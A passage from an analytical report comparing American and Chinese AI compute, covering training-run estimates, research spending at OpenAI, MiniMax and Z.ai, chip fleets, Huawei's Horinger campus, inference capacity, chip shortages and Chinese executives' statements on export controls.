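| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot AI | Perhaps 2 × 10²⁵ | Total parameters and an assumption |
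| Most 2026 Claude models | Anthropic | Below 10²⁶ | Company statement |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Estimate |

The figures for o1 and for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate in the database and that OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google account for all the top seven.

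The estimate for Kimi K3 is the least reliable. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) gives its total size as 2.8 trillion parameters, but training compute depends on how many are active for each token. If 3% are active, as in LongCat-2.0, and Moonshot trained on 35 trillion tokens, as Meituan did, the result is 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Either assumption could easily be wrong by half.

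In the first pair, training the American model took about 10 times as many operations as training the Chinese one. In 2026 the ratio depends almost entirely on which models one compares. GPT-6 Astra took about 94 times as many operations as LongCat-2.0 and about 50 times as many as the assumed figure for K3. A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have taken less than 6 times as many as K3. The ratio could therefore have risen ninefold or fallen by almost half.

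About half of the notable models in the database have no training compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models. Chinese developers often publish a model's parameter count and sometimes its training data, while the largest American developers generally publish neither, so estimates for American models are usually more speculative.

In April 2026, before most of these models appeared, Epoch AI judged that the gap in training compute between the best Chinese and American models had grown, "though not dramatically so". It cautioned that the best models don't always use the most compute. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, for example, were probably inefficient for their size, which would make the American compute lead look larger without making American models better. Epoch AI also guessed, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute had not changed much. It based this guess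 partly on the steady gap in capabilities, so the guess is not independent evidence that compute explains capabilities.

### Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist about how labs might limit the pace of development. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, adds that the statement covers some models that advanced the frontier and that many took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

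Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it cannot see their data. If he is right, other American labs use more compute to train a comparable model, and Claude's training compute is a poor basis for estimating GPT-6 Astra's.

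In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the outside estimator Vladimir Nesov said he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. He now guesses about 25,000 H100s' worth. His hardware estimate would have fallen further, but he also now thinks that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which needs twice as much hardware as 8-bit for the same number of operations. Epoch AI's database does not adjust for this difference, so a comparison of two models can be off by a factor of two even when both operation counts are right.

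Nesov's old figure implied that an Opus model took 30 times as many operations to train as LongCat-2.0, while the new ceiling implies less than 10 times as many. The training gap for Anthropic's ordinary releases was therefore at least three times smaller than this outside estimate suggested. The correction may not apply to the company's largest models, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could be above the ceiling.

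The disclosure also makes single training runs a less useful measure of the gap. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one run, because better algorithms have driven most recent gains. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). An American lab could therefore train models of about the same size as a Chinese lab's while using vastly more compute to work out how to train them.

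### The research behind the final run

Denain and Wu estimated how much of that research spending falls outside the final runs. Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), disclosed their R&D computing spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations used to train each lab's published models, converted it into dollars using a range of rental prices and chip efficiencies, and divided the result by the disclosed spending. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

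| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Spending on final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs and 35 times as much on all research computing. For Z.ai, the ratios are 18 and 23. Comparing only final training runs therefore understates OpenAI's lead over both companies, by more than half in MiniMax's case.

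MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, and OpenAI's spending on final runs is 28 times MiniMax's. The ratios also compare spending rather than computing operations, and research jobs tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Z.ai's disclosed figure leaves out the cost of hardware the company owns, though it seems to rely mainly on rented computing.

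Labs that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published papers, rumours and the leaders' models. MiniMax's high share of compute spent on final training runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. The figures cover only three companies and have wide error ranges, so they cannot show how much imitation reduces the compute needed to catch up.

Total spending, including the cost of running models for users, was just as uneven. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI's lead was even larger. ByteDance and Alibaba probably spend far more than MiniMax and Z.ai, so the ratio between the two countries' best-equipped labs is likely to be smaller.

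Money explains much of this gap. MiniMax and Z.ai relied mainly on rented chips, and $141 million or $216 million would not have paid for anything close to OpenAI's research programme, even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's products. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Export controls may have held back Chinese revenue by limiting how many users a lab can serve, but they are unlikely to account for a fiftyfold difference.

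DeepSeek may now be limited more by the supply of chips than by money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that he wants to spend the company's new funds within six months. The first round alone raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). 虎嗅网's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950-series chips. At the recent price of 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, they would cost 40 billion yuan, which the first round would cover. But the 950DT has been delayed, so Huawei may not be able to deliver them quickly. A lab that has the money for chips but cannot get them is much better evidence that the controls are having an effect than a lab that never had the money.

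### How fast the labs' fleets have grown

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips, owned or rented, five American developers used at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
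| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure has the best support because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the power into H100e using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and assumptions about which ones OpenAI had. A separate calculation from reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gave a similar result. The estimates for Google and Meta are less certain because both companies divide their chips among AI labs, recommender systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

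OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. The dataset includes no Chinese labs, but OpenAI can be compared with China as a whole. In late 2023 Chinese companies probably used 250,000 to 290,000 H100e, counting legal purchases and a modest allowance for other sources. OpenAI therefore had about 35% to 40% as much compute as all Chinese companies combined. By the end of 2025 it had about 61% as much, based on ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.84 million H100e for China.

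That rise suggests that the best-equipped American labs have gained on China faster than the United States as a whole has. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI's proportion would have stayed at about 36% if Chinese companies had 4.8 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's range. An individual Chinese lab could also have grown faster than the national total.

American labs have been taking a growing share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world total grew threefold. At those rates, OpenAI's lead over an average Chinese user of chips would widen by a third each year even if the ratio between the two countries stayed the same. The controls would not cause that increase, which comes from American labs outbidding other customers.

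The growth continued in 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If DeepSeek spent its 50 billion yuan evenly over two quarters, it would spend about $3.7 billion a quarter, more than a third of what Anthropic spent. Part of DeepSeek's money would buy chips that last for years, whereas Anthropic mostly rents its compute. But DeepSeek would pay far more for each H100e, and the spending is still only a plan.

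### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

Satellite images offer some evidence of how much compute China has assembled at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a campus near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei began clearing land in October 2023. Epoch AI looks for signs that the site is operating, such as moving fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers, then estimates power from the cooling equipment and compute from the chips likely to be inside.

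The first building was running by June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. A second brought the total to 41,000 in May 2026, and a third to 81,000 in August. Epoch AI expects 104,000 by the end of December and 141,000 in early 2028. The campus contains Ascend 910B and 910C chips, draws about 170 megawatts for computing and has cost an estimated $6.4 billion.

xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, is in a different class. In May 2026 the company was aiming to expand it to about 1.4 million H100e. Horinger has about 6% of that, or 7% if Colossus 2 has so far reached 1.2 million. Even the older Colossus 1, which xAI has rented to Anthropic, has about 300,000 H100e, nearly four times Horinger's total.

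Huawei's chips also need much more electricity for the same computing power. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 1.1 kilowatts across OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. To match an American site, a Chinese company using Huawei's chips would therefore have to obtain both the chips and roughly twice as much power.

Horinger could still train a large model. Its chips are rated at about 8 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second in total. At the 11.67% to 34.22% of rated speed that the Shenzhen team got from its 910Cs, and if Huawei could link the whole campus into one system:

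- A model of 10²⁶ operations would take between 42 and 124 days.
- A model the size of GPT-6 Astra would take between 13 months and more than three years.

A lab could accept the first schedule, but on the second, even in the better case, its model would probably be obsolete before training ended. These times are optimistic because the chips are spread across three buildings in two zones, and Huawei may rent them to several customers at once.

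### Concentrating China's chips in one lab

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis written before the end of 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China needs only enough compute in one place for at least one lab to match the leading American training runs. CSIS thought that China could already match xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis and might later assemble 300,000 to 500,000 chips or more.

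CSIS gives China 4.6 million AI chips in one passage and 4.8 million in another, and the United States 14.3 million. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips are H20s and similar models, which at the H20's rating amount to only 284,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.81 million H100e inside China is a better starting point than the raw chip count.

The table tests the argument against that total. It assumes that chips run at 30% of their rated speed and that a final training run lasts 90 days and uses 9.6% of a year's research compute, the proportion Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's spending. It leaves out chips for serving users.

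| Requirement | Model of 10²⁶ operations | Model of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for the final run (H100e) | 43,000 | 407,000 |
| Chips for a year of research, including the final run (H100e) | 111,000 | 1.05 million |
| Research chips as a share of all compute inside China | 6% | 58% |

CSIS is right about models like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, because one Chinese lab could get enough chips for such a model, and for the experiments behind it, without taking a large part of the national supply. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascends, at about half an H100e each, would supply roughly 80,000 H100e, most of what the lab would need. But if the lab ran Huawei's chips at the Shenzhen team's initial efficiency, it would need about 285,000 H100e.

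If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is roughly right, the argument fails for a model that large, because one lab would need more than half of the compute in China. Much of that compute is H20s, older Nvidia chips and Ascends, which don't all use the same software and are spread across many companies' data centres. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would lose chips they need for their own products. A lab that copied American methods could run fewer experiments, but the final training run alone would take more than a fifth of China's chips for three months.

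CSIS expects Beijing to overcome these obstacles by centralising control, and cites a national network meant to pool computing power. Such a network suits many small jobs better than one large training run. CSIS notes that Chinese developers are reportedly already training models across several data centres, which could ease this problem, but spreading a run over long distances remains difficult.

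So far, individual companies seem to be doing more to concentrate compute. DeepSeek and Zhipu are each building a gigawatt-scale data centre, according to 虎嗅网. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, one gigawatt supports about 480,000 H100e. Filling both sites with Huawei's chips would therefore take about 960,000 H100e, more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects the company to produce in 2026. CSIS thought that concentrating compute would eventually fail, once a single model required millions of chips, but two labs with gigawatt sites would reach the limits of Huawei's production well before then.

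## Capacity to run models for users

The United States has about five times as much compute as Chinese companies use, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). But this unit undervalues both China's H20s and the newest American systems for running models for users, because that needs different things from a chip than training does.

### Why memory often limits a chip

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token it must read the model's active parameters from memory. The slower of the two jobs, reading or arithmetic, sets the pace:

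time per token = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations needed ÷ operations per second)

Operators serve many users together because the chip can then read the model's parameters once to produce a token for each user. But the chip also has to store and read a separate record of every conversation. Long conversations fill the memory, so fewer users can share the chip.

A hypothetical model with 30 billion one-byte parameters illustrates how much this matters. It takes up 30 gigabytes and needs about 60 billion operations per token. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads 4 terabytes per second. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The table's figures apply when both chips reach their rated speeds and the operator serves as many users at once as the memory allows.

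| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Users at once, long conversations (2 gigabytes each) | 33 | 25 |
| Tokens per second for all of them | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Users at once, short conversations (0.1 gigabytes each) | 660 | 500 |
| Tokens per second for all of them | 4,900 | 21,000 |

With long conversations, the H20 produces about a third more output than the H100. With short ones, its limited computing power holds it to less than a quarter of the H100's output. In prefill, it performs at roughly 0.15 times the H100's speed, as its H100e rating implies. ChinaTalk's view that the H20 is arguably the better chip for inference is therefore right for some services but badly wrong for others.

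### Four chips on two measures

| Chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 | 3.2 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| B300 | 268 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The 910C's bandwidth is an engineering estimate from *Escape Velocity*, by the advisory firm Futurum, and the B300's bandwidth is from Epoch AI. A B300 does arithmetic nearly 17 times as fast as an H20 but reads memory only twice as fast.

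China's 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but to about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend chips gain much less when measured by bandwidth. The 910B has four memory stacks to the 910C's eight, which suggests it has half the bandwidth. If so, the H20s and Ascends together rise from the equivalent of 925,000 H100s to 2.7 million. The American total would change little, at least to the extent that it consists of H100s and Blackwells, so the ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall from about 5 to about 3. This measure is generous to China, because bandwidth is the limit only in decode, when the model generates its output, and only when conversations are long or users are few.

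The choice of measure also changed the forecast of Chinese chip purchases from early 2026, which proved too high once Beijing held back the H200. It valued the expected chips at about 320,000 B300s for training but 670,000 for inference. Bandwidth alone explains only part of the increase:

- 480,000 H200s × 4.8 ÷ 8 = 288,000.
- 260,000 Ascend 910Cs × 3.2 ÷ 8 = 104,000.
- Smuggled chips, left unchanged ≈ 48,000.

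These add up to 440,000. The total would reach 670,000 only if an H200 could do about as much inference as a B300. IFP also estimated that H200s and Blackwells are nearly equal for many inference workloads, but it was apparently comparing them per dollar rather than per chip, since it translated a 1.5-fold Blackwell advantage in training into 50% extra cost. It estimated that Blackwells have up to a fivefold advantage on the workloads that suit them best. Tests later in the year found much larger differences.

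### Agents and the Inference Performance Index

An AI agent carries out a long task, such as repairing a program, by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The record of its work grows very long, while each response it requests from the model is short. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

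According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index rates a GB300, which is a B300 sold with Nvidia's own central processor, at roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work. The GB300 does arithmetic only 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so one H100e of GB300s has about the capacity of ten H100s for agentic work.

Part of the advantage comes from the links between chips. A B300 in a group of 72 does about 1.9 times as much of this work as the same chip in a group of eight. Larger groups help because the largest models need a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total, too little for the model alone. Eight B300s can hold it, and 72 of them have more than 19,000 gigabytes, which leaves room for many conversations. NVIDIA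 claims that its 72-chip GB300 system produces up to 80 times as much output per megawatt with K3 as a group of eight H200s. It claims a gain of up to 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is small enough to fit in eight H200s at half a byte per parameter.

Nvidia benefits from such figures, but an outside benchmark gives similar ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold difference.

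A speed requirement can exaggerate the gap because it excludes chips that narrowly miss it, even though they could still serve users more slowly. Nexithon Technologies reports results for Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, that show how much capacity depends on the speed a provider promises. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user, and some users waited more than nine seconds for their first token. With five requests at once, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. A Chinese provider with older chips can serve far more people if they accept slower service.

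Better engineering also gets more output from old chips. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B300s for 512 simultaneous coding sessions. When they added shared storage for the records of earlier work, each chip produced 3.7 times as much per hour. Without it, 60% of the prefill work was repeated calculation. Both companies sell this kind of infrastructure, but others use the technique too. DeepSeek said in March 2025 that it already drew more than half of its input tokens from such a store.

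Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, which means the average H100e in the world became almost 1.8 times as productive for agents in that year. If China's average chip did not improve, H100e totals understate the growth of the American lead in running agents by at least that factor. The true effect is probably smaller, because Chinese companies got some of the new hardware by smuggling some Blackwells and renting others abroad.

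The 25-fold advantage over an H100 cannot be assumed to hold over Huawei's chips. Older Nvidia servers are limited because they connect chips only in small groups, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does not have this problem. It has about 49,000 gigabytes of memory and a combined bandwidth of 1,230 terabytes per second, both more than twice the figures for 72 B300s, though it has weaknesses in software and power consumption.

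### Estimating China's compute from demand

ChinaTalk's second estimate of China's compute starts with the work that Chinese companies need done. It adds up chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and concludes that they would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. It then makes three calculations:

- Inference: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e, because chips that serve users sit partly idle at night and between requests.
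- Training: 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 working hours per chip ≈ 128,000 H100e.
- Total: about 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e, because many chips are in transit, in reserve or not yet fully installed.

ChinaTalk scales up its training figure from DeepSeek-V3's published chip-hours, which it raises by half because it suspects Chinese labs of underreporting. The largest item in the inference figure is 50,000 H100e for business customers. ChinaTalk estimates US business demand partly from what OpenAI has disclosed about its biggest customers, and assumes that Chinese demand is 40% as large. The roughly 300 million casual users, who send a few short queries a day, need only around 1,000 H100e.

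The result matches ChinaTalk's count of chips almost exactly, but the match depends on the final division by 0.20. ChinaTalk based that 20% assumption on conversations and commonly proposed ranges rather than Chinese data. At 10% the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The division also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the total it divides by 20% already includes idle chips. Averaged over the year, training occupies about 34,000 H100e. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000 in use, and dividing that by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

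Another weak point is the assumed number of tokens a chip can process. For business use, ChinaTalk assumes about 0.8 million per H100e-hour. DeepSeek reported processing 776 billion tokens in one day at the end of February 2025 on an average of about 1,800 H800s, or roughly 18 million per chip-hour. China's National Data Administration put the country's use at more than 30 trillion tokens a day by the end of June 2025. Serving that volume would take about 1.6 million H100e at ChinaTalk's rate but only 70,000 at DeepSeek's. Large models take more compute per token than small ones, so neither rate fits the whole country, but the 237,000 estimate could easily be off by a factor of several.

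The two writers worked separately, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that both could still be wrong in ways that cancel out. The demand estimate shows that 2.8 million is plausible but adds very little further confidence.

A country with spare chips could have to ration them within a year, even without new restrictions. Global token use has grown about fivefold a year, according to ChinaTalk. If Chinese inference grew that fast during 2026 with no gains in efficiency, serving and training would need about 2.3 million H100e, up from 558,000. That is four-fifths of the stock in ChinaTalk's count, before any allowance for chips in transit.

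### Shortages in both countries

DeepSeek was the first to run short of capacity. On 27 January 2025, a week after it released R1, it limited new registrations and blamed cyberattacks. From 6 to 25 February, it stopped accepting payments from developers because its servers were overloaded. DeepSeek lacked chips at short notice even though China as a whole had enough. A few days after payments resumed, it was serving the public with roughly 1,800 H800s, a tiny part of China's supply. Chinese companies had bought the equivalent of about 155,000 H100s in the first year of controls alone.

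The signs in 2026 point to a broader shortage. In January Z.ai capped daily sales of its subscription for programmers because demand had outrun its computing capacity, and in February it raised the price. By the autumn, Huawei and other Chinese designers were charging more for chips, and the Ascend 950DT was running late. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance has booked half of the Ascend 950 production line and that Alibaba and Tencent want hundreds of thousands each. Suppose Huawei makes its planned 750,000 950PRs this year and no 950DTs:

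375,000 for ByteDance + at least 200,000 each for Alibaba and Tencent = 775,000

If their orders were filled, three customers would take more than the whole year's output, and DeepSeek would get none of the 160,000 Ascend 950s it plans to install. Some of those orders may never be delivered, though, and companies that expect a shortage often order more than they need.

Some Chinese hardware has meanwhile gone unused. *China's Compute Year in Review*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes "all-in-one machines", servers sold with AI models already installed. They were everywhere at trade shows, but within four months hardly anyone was buying them, partly because customers lacked the skills to maintain them. The craze for leasing compute has also faded. Leading labs can be short of chips while machines elsewhere sit idle, because a lab that needs thousands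 of chips in one place can't use chips scattered among many owners.

American labs have rationed their services too. OpenAI temporarily limited image generation in March 2025, when a new feature overloaded its chips, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits for heavy users of Claude that August. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that worldwide demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Usage limits at a Chinese lab are therefore, by themselves, poor evidence that export controls are constraining it.

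Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest American cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. These companies can respond to a shortage by buying Nvidia's best chips, while a Chinese company with the same money has to wait for Huawei's chips, buy smuggled ones or rent computing power abroad. Persistent queues and rising prices for weaker chips are better evidence of a supply constraint than a few weeks of overloaded servers.

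Judging by token volumes, Chinese services kept growing under the controls. The National Data Administration's figure of 30 trillion tokens a day was about 300 times the level at the start of 2024. Google alone reported a similar volume, about 980 trillion a month, in July 2025. China's stock of legally bought American chips only about doubled over a similar period, so most of the growth must have come from other chips, smaller models, better software and machines that had been idle.

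Token counts are also a weaker measure of Chinese capacity when a model is free to download. DeepSeek's share of traffic on Vercel AI Gateway, a service that connects developers to many labs' models, rose from under 1% to 17% in the month it released V4, according to China AI Dispatch. But any cloud company with enough chips can run V4, as Nebius did, so some of those tokens may have come from data centres outside China.

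### Whether deployment suffers more than training

The comparison of chips suggests that the October 2023 rule hurt Chinese labs more in training models than in serving them, contrary to a common view of the controls. The rule left China with the H20, which has a seventeenth of a B300's arithmetic speed but half its bandwidth. ChinaTalk therefore argues that China may have ample compute for inference while a lack of the best chips slows the training of its next leading models. Blablová and Rahman also expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, even though they could train on Chinese ones at extra cost.

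Later restrictions fell more heavily on inference. The December 2024 controls restricted high-bandwidth memory, the component that matters most in decode, and the April 2025 licence requirement stopped sales of the H20, the legal chip best suited to decode. Beijing then added to the shortage by restricting H200 imports. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong have as much memory bandwidth as about 860,000 H100s, or nearly a third of the combined bandwidth of all China's H20s and Ascends.

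Deployment also has no natural limit. By the estimate in the previous section, a lab needs about 111,000 H100e to train a model with 10²⁶ operations and do a year of research around it, and can then stop adding chips, while a successful product needs more every month. Chips rented in Malaysia can help with training, but Chinese rules on exporting user data make them harder to use for customers in China. The claim is therefore fairly convincing for a lab like DeepSeek, with popular models of moderate size, and strongest for agents, where China's older Nvidia servers compare worst with the latest American systems. It is weak for a lab that wants to train a model as large as GPT-6 Astra, which would need more than half of the compute in China before serving any users.

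Serving users also competes with research and training for the same chips. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it moved chips from serving to research and training at night, when fewer people were using its models. Keeping chips on research makes a lab appear to have a deployment problem, while using them to serve users delays its next model. A lab can partly avoid this tradeoff by publishing its model's weights, which lets foreign cloud companies serve the model on chips the lab could not buy, but those companies keep most of the revenue.

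## What companies say about the gap

Chinese executives know how many chips their companies have, while outsiders can only estimate. Several have told reporters or investors that they need more, and three have blamed US restrictions, but none has said that the restrictions widened the compute gap. Only Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that a gap with the United States may be growing, and he was talking about models rather than chips.

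All of them had something to gain or lose by speaking, so their admissions are most believable when they hurt the speaker. A founder who is raising money benefits from saying the company needs a lot of chips, and an executive who expects to miss a target benefits from blaming the US government. The Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese chips, so executives also have a reason to praise the domestic supply.

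| Speaker | Date and audience | Reports a shortage | Says a gap is growing | Blames the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024, business press | Yes | No | Yes |
| Martin Lau, Tencent | November 2025, investors | Yes | No | No |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | January 2026, conference | No | Perhaps, in models | No |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026, same conference | Yes | No | Unclear |
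| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | May 2026, investors (leaked) | Yes | No | In part |
| Martin Lau, Tencent | November 2026, investors | Expects one for training | No | Yes |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | November 2026, investors | Expects one | No | Yes |

Six of the seven statements mention a current or expected shortage, and one mentions a growing gap. In four of the seven, the speaker blames the restrictions.

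### Liang Wenfeng in July 2024

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made the plainest early complaint about the chip controls in an interview with an offshoot of the Chinese business site 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Asked whether he planned to raise money, Liang said he did not. He said money had never been the problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

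This is fairly good evidence. DeepSeek lived on money from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, so he had no outside investors to impress.

Liang also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model structure and training, and another to less efficient use of data. By his account, these weaker methods increased the number of chips Chinese labs needed, while the bans limited DeepSeek's supply.

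The interview does not show how short of chips DeepSeek was. According to ChinaTalk, the company publicly acknowledged having 10,000 A100s, or about 3,200 H100e, while Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that it had more than 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. If those were mostly H800s, his figure is more than 15 times the company's when both are measured in H100e.

### The transcript that leaked in July 2026

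Liang later changed his mind about outside money. The Information (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed DeepSeek and prompted its first fundraising. In May 2026 Liang spent about four hours answering investors' questions, and a transcript began circulating online in July.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript when the Chinese press reported on it, and Bloomberg had not verified it, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). But the meeting almost certainly took place. *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (TMTPost, 2026) reported Liang's message to investors on 22 May, and *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) described a "four-hour meeting" in June. The recording runs for 3 hours and 44 minutes, according to *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026).

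Fan and Li's sources also say that DeepSeek paused a second fundraising round partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him. That suggests the leak was broadly accurate, though a forgery could also have frustrated him. The individual figures are less reliable, since someone could have misheard or altered a number in an unofficial recording.

"The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," Liang said, according to minutes quoted by Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. As reasons for the shortfall, he gave both the restrictions on buying advanced chips and China's lower investment. He also gave several figures:

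- DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which arrived in the two months before the meeting.
- It trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months, and hopes to reduce this to between three and six.
- It has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.
- The largest models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, roughly ten times as many as China's most advanced models.

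Liang's figure of a twentieth may refer to the compute used for particular models, such as R1, which took about a tenth as much as OpenAI's o1. It cannot refer to whole fleets, because OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, 87 times DeepSeek's stock.

Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all its new money on computing. This seems too pessimistic for the final training run alone. The calculation below assumes 35 trillion tokens of training data, as Meituan used, and this autumn's price for Huawei's Ascend 950DT:

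- 6 × 800 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations needed.
- 50 billion yuan ÷ 250,000 yuan per chip = 200,000 chips, or about 100,000 H100e.
- At 30% of their rated 16-bit speed, these chips would finish in about 65 days.

The claim is more plausible if Liang was including research. If the final run used the same 9.6% share of research computing as at OpenAI, the whole programme would occupy these chips for almost two years. The money would also have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff.

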